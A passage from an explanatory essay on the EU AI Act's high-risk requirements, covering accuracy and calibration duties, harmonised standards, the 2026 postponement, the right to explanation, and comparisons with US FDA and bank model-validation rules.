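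The articles don't mention calibration either. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics", but lets the provider choose the metrics. The pneumonia model's developer could declare only an accuracy of 90%, even though the rule that calls everyone healthy is also 90% accurate.

A regulator could object that accuracy alone is a poor metric for diagnostic software, since Article 9 requires test metrics to be appropriate to the system's purpose. But the regulator would have to win that argument for each product. A rule requiring such software to report sensitivity and specificity would settle it in advance.

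The case for calibration is similar. Article 13 requires, where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output. A model that reports 90% confidence in its pneumonia diagnoses when only half of them are correct would mislead a radiologist, so the developer arguably has to correct the probabilities or disclose the problem. The developer could also avoid the issue by displaying only "pneumonia" or "healthy", but this would leave the radiologist worse informed.

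### Where the wording helps and where it falls short

Some of the duties are useful even without numerical requirements. Article 10 requires providers to address the assumptions behind their data, particularly what the data are supposed to measure. Under this duty, Epic would have had to examine whether the billing codes behind its first sepsis model measured sepsis. An assessor who read its answer might have asked how well the model performed before clinicians had acted, when a warning is most useful.

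The same article requires data that reflect the geographical and functional setting of use, as far as is necessary for the intended purpose. A developer that trained only on Hospital A's X-rays would have trouble justifying the claim that the model works in any hospital. The developer could narrow the claim to hospitals with the same machines, or collect more data. But "sufficiently representative" has no agreed statistical meaning. If 2% of the patients in a dataset are over 85, that share might match the population exactly, and there might still be too few of these patients to show how well the model works for them.

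Article 13 may be the most valuable of the duties for a hospital. It requires the instructions to state the accuracy the hospital can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. A new type of scanner is foreseeable, so a developer should have to mention it. But a developer who has never tested the model on another scanner can honestly warn that accuracy "may vary" without knowing whether sensitivity would fall by one percentage point or twenty.

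Article 15 also treats accidents and attacks separately. One paragraph requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which probably covers much of what researchers call distribution shift, although the article doesn't use the term. Another covers poisoned training data and adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. One practical difficulty is that an adversarial test needs a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, and the article gives none. The choice of limit can affect the result, since a model that withstands changes of one brightness step per pixel may fail when the changes are four steps.

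Protecting a model against attack can also lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Article 9 requires providers to consider how the requirements interact and to find "an appropriate balance" between them. This is sensible because the properties often conflict, but two developers could strike very different balances and both claim to comply.

The evidence gives most reason to worry about the duty of human oversight. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to override or stop it, and the provider must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians confirmed that they understood what a withheld prediction meant, but still missed more treatments than they did without the model. The article would be stronger if it required evidence that reviewers catch a reasonable share of the system's mistakes.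 A hospital could gather such evidence by testing its own radiologists with known misreadings.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect performance data, including data from deployers, but some of the information it needs may be unavailable. For example, the developer of the pneumonia model can't learn about missed cases if no hospital rechecks the patients the model cleared. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

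Most providers of Annex III systems will also assess themselves. Only biometric systems on that list currently require an outside assessor, so a company that sells credit-scoring software can certify that its own data are representative and its residual risk is acceptable. An authority can inspect the documents later. The pneumonia model would get an outside assessment before sale because it is a medical device.

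### Harmonised standards

European lawmakers expected technical standards to fill most of these gaps. The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, dates this approach to 1985, when the EU began to limit its product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards bodies. For the AI Act it works in four steps:

1. The Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on particular requirements.
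2. Their joint committee on AI drafts the standards. EU officials attend its meetings but don't take part in the drafting.
3. The Commission checks whether each published standard reflects the law.
4. If it does, the Commission has a reference to the standard published in the EU's Official Journal.

After the last step, anyone who follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators presume that the system meets the law's requirements. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* applies this presumption only "to the extent that" the standard covers those requirements, so a standard on data quality would not help a developer whose model is badly calibrated. Following a standard is voluntary, but a developer who chooses another method has to show that it is good enough.

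A standard for diagnostic software could supply much of what is missing without setting a minimum performance score. It could require developers to report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, test on at least one hospital that supplied no training data, measure calibration separately at each site, and have experts recheck a random sample of the test labels. Regulators could then compare two pneumonia models directly, which they can't do if one developer reports accuracy and the other AUROC.

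The standards are very late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. It governs how a company organises its work, so it might require the pneumonia model's developer to keep a testing procedure, but the standards on what a good test looks like were still in development.

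As a fallback, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" itself under Article 41 if certain conditions are met. That would be quicker than waiting for the committee, but the Commission would then have to write the technical detail that the 1985 approach was meant to keep out of legislation.

### The postponement

The lack of standards led lawmakers to delay the duties. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. The Parliament's briefing dates its adoption to 29 May, which can't be right, because the regulation records Parliament's vote on 16 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before many of the high-risk duties would have started to apply.

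| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as the pneumonia model | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament and Council gave as their main reasons for the delay that the standards weren't ready and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Applying the duties on time would have made compliance more expensive than planned, because each company would have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" meant.

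For some systems, the delay lasts longer than the two dates suggest. A provider that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could buy a pneumonia model in 2030 that has never had to comply with these articles because the first copy was sold in July 2028, though medical device law would still apply. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

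This exemption could discourage useful updates. A developer whose model has drifted might want to retrain it with data from newer scanners, but a significant redesign would make all the duties apply, so some developers may prefer to leave the old model unchanged.

The Commission may also reduce the duties for regulated products before they apply. The amended Act requires it to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law gives equal or better protection, so that providers can skip the overlapping requirement. For medical devices this could remove duplication, since device makers already manage risk and monitor their products. But if the Commission doesn't compare the two laws carefully, it could also remove duties that only the AI Act imposes, such as examining what the training labels measure.

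### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most Annex III systems, so it could help a rejected job applicant. It doesn't cover a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, so a patient could not use it to ask why the pneumonia model found no sign of disease.

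It's also unclear who can use the right today. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists it as applying from 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone it. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, and the exemption for systems already on the market also covers deployers. Read literally, these provisions leave an applicant refused a loan in late 2026 with little to rely on under the Act.

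That applicant may have a stronger claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know why.

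The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. A detailed description of every step would not be enough either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far changes in her personal data would have changed the result. If the firm believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

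The court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 600, and an applicant scores 580. If the lender reruns the model with €300 added to her monthly income and gets 604, it can truthfully tell her that the extra income would have changed the decision. Rerunning the model is more reliable than inferring the answer from SHAP scores, which Bilodeau and colleagues showed can be no better than guessing for such questions.

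A true counterfactual can leave out what the applicant most needs to know. If changing only her postcode would also have raised the score to 610, an explanation that mentions only income omits a reason she might want to challenge. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, a lender would have to test the features people have most reason to contest, not just those that are easiest to talk about.

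Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which is why a contribution published by AlgoSoc describes it as standing in the shadow of the GDPR. Its main addition is that it can cover decisions in which a person takes part. If a loan officer considers a score alongside other evidence and then refuses the loan, the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 could.

### Sector rules in the United States

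The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act. Its rules vary by sector, and some are more practical than Europe's on particular points.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows developers to update a medical model without a new application if the changes are described in a plan it has already authorised. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that developers submit this "predetermined change control plan" with their original application. The plan describes the changes the developer expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and the benefits and risks.

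For the pneumonia model, a plan might allow the developer to adjust the threshold for two new types of scanner, provided that sensitivity is at least 85% and specificity at least 88% on 1,000 new patients scanned on each. If sensitivity were 80%, as in the earlier scanner example, the plan would not permit the release. The FDA doesn't set the same minimums for all devices, but it sees the developer's minimums before the change is made. The AI Act allows something similar, since changes that a provider planned in its first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. It gives much less detail than the FDA about what such a plan should contain.

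FDA rules help only if a product comes under them. The first Epic sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA review.

Bank regulators instead put the burden on the organisation that uses the model. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have their models validated by people independent of those who built them. The validators were to examine the model's design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what later happened. The regulators called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise to find a model's faults and enough influence to get them fixed. The guidance covered models that a bank had bought as well as its own.

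A hospital that followed the same approach would have tested the Epic model before relying on it, and might have found the problem that the Michigan team reported years later. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and follow the instructions for use, but it does not require a hospital to validate a model on its own patients first. That is a larger gap than the lack of a minimum accuracy requirement, because performance varies so much between sites.

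Since the 1970s, US federal law has also entitled credit applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal. Lenders have this duty whether a person or a model made the decision, and whether or not the model is classified as high-risk.

The NIST framework covers more of the properties than any of these rules, but it is voluntary. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, so a hospital could follow the framework closely and still document that it accepts a sensitivity of 60%.

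### Whether acceptable risk is the same as trustworthiness

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford examine the draft law and argue that the EU treats "trustworthy" as if it meant "of acceptable risk". The Act promises trustworthy AI but provides a procedure for reducing risks until someone judges them acceptable. Drawing on research into trust in public institutions, they call this view of trust too simple and doubt that the EU can engineer citizens' trust this way. People may still distrust systems that pass, or trust systems that don't deserve it.

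A defender of the Act can concede the part of this objection that concerns trust as an attitude. A regulator can't make patients trust a model, but it can try to ensure that they have good reason to rely on it. Limiting risk is a reasonable place to start for that narrower aim.

The harder part of the objection is about who accepts the risk. The pneumonia model misses 10 of every 100 ill patients. If the misses are spread evenly, ill patients in every group have a 10% chance of being missed. If all ten fall in a group of 20 ill patients with an unusual lung shape, the chance is 50% in that group and zero for everyone else. A developer who looked only at the total number of misses would judge the two situations equally acceptable. Article 13 requires results for specific groups only "when appropriate", and under Article 9 patients have no say in whether the risk is acceptable.

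*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* tries to make "acceptable" more specific by linking it to established legal principles, including the rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under that rule, a company must keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. For example, a second radiologist could reread the X-rays of the 820 patients whom the pneumonia model clears out of every 1,000. If the radiologist found all ten missed cases, each would take an average of 82 readings to find. Someone would still have to decide whether that is worthwhile, but they would have to give reasons and figures, which is better than simply declaring the risk acceptable.

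### Whether the law demands too much or too little

Raposo (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the demands are excessive. Critics had good reason to say this of the early drafts. The Commission's 2021 proposal required datasets to be "free of errors and complete", which no large dataset could be. Northcutt and colleagues found wrong labels in all ten of the well-known datasets they checked, including the handwritten digits that beginners practise on.

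The final text softened this to "to the best extent possible", and other articles have similar qualifiers. These make the duties achievable but harder to predict. A small company has to guess how much relabelling is enough, and a wrong guess can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower (for larger companies, whichever is higher). The Act already offered small and medium-sized companies some relief, including a simplified documentation form. The 2026 amendment extended that form to somewhat larger firms. It also let all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, which had been open only to the very smallest.

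The two complaints are compatible. A company can spend a lot on documents, legal advice and assessments without the law requiring it to show that its probabilities are accurate. More precise technical requirements could make compliance cheaper, because the company would know when it had met them.

Regulators have reasons to leave those requirements out of the law. The AI Act covers both exam scoring and surgical robots, and no single accuracy requirement would suit both. Technical methods also change faster than legislation. A law written in 2017 might have required developers to correct overconfidence, but Hekler and colleagues found that some newer image models were underconfident. Parliament and Council dropped a plan for a mandatory monitoring template, arguing that providers needed the flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisations.

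The evidence on sepsis prediction supports leaving numerical thresholds out of the law. The second Epic model needed very different alert thresholds at Michigan and Emory, so a threshold fixed in law would have been wrong for at least one of them. The law could still require every hospital to measure sensitivity on its own patients before relying on a model, and let the hospital choose its own threshold as long as it justifies the choice.
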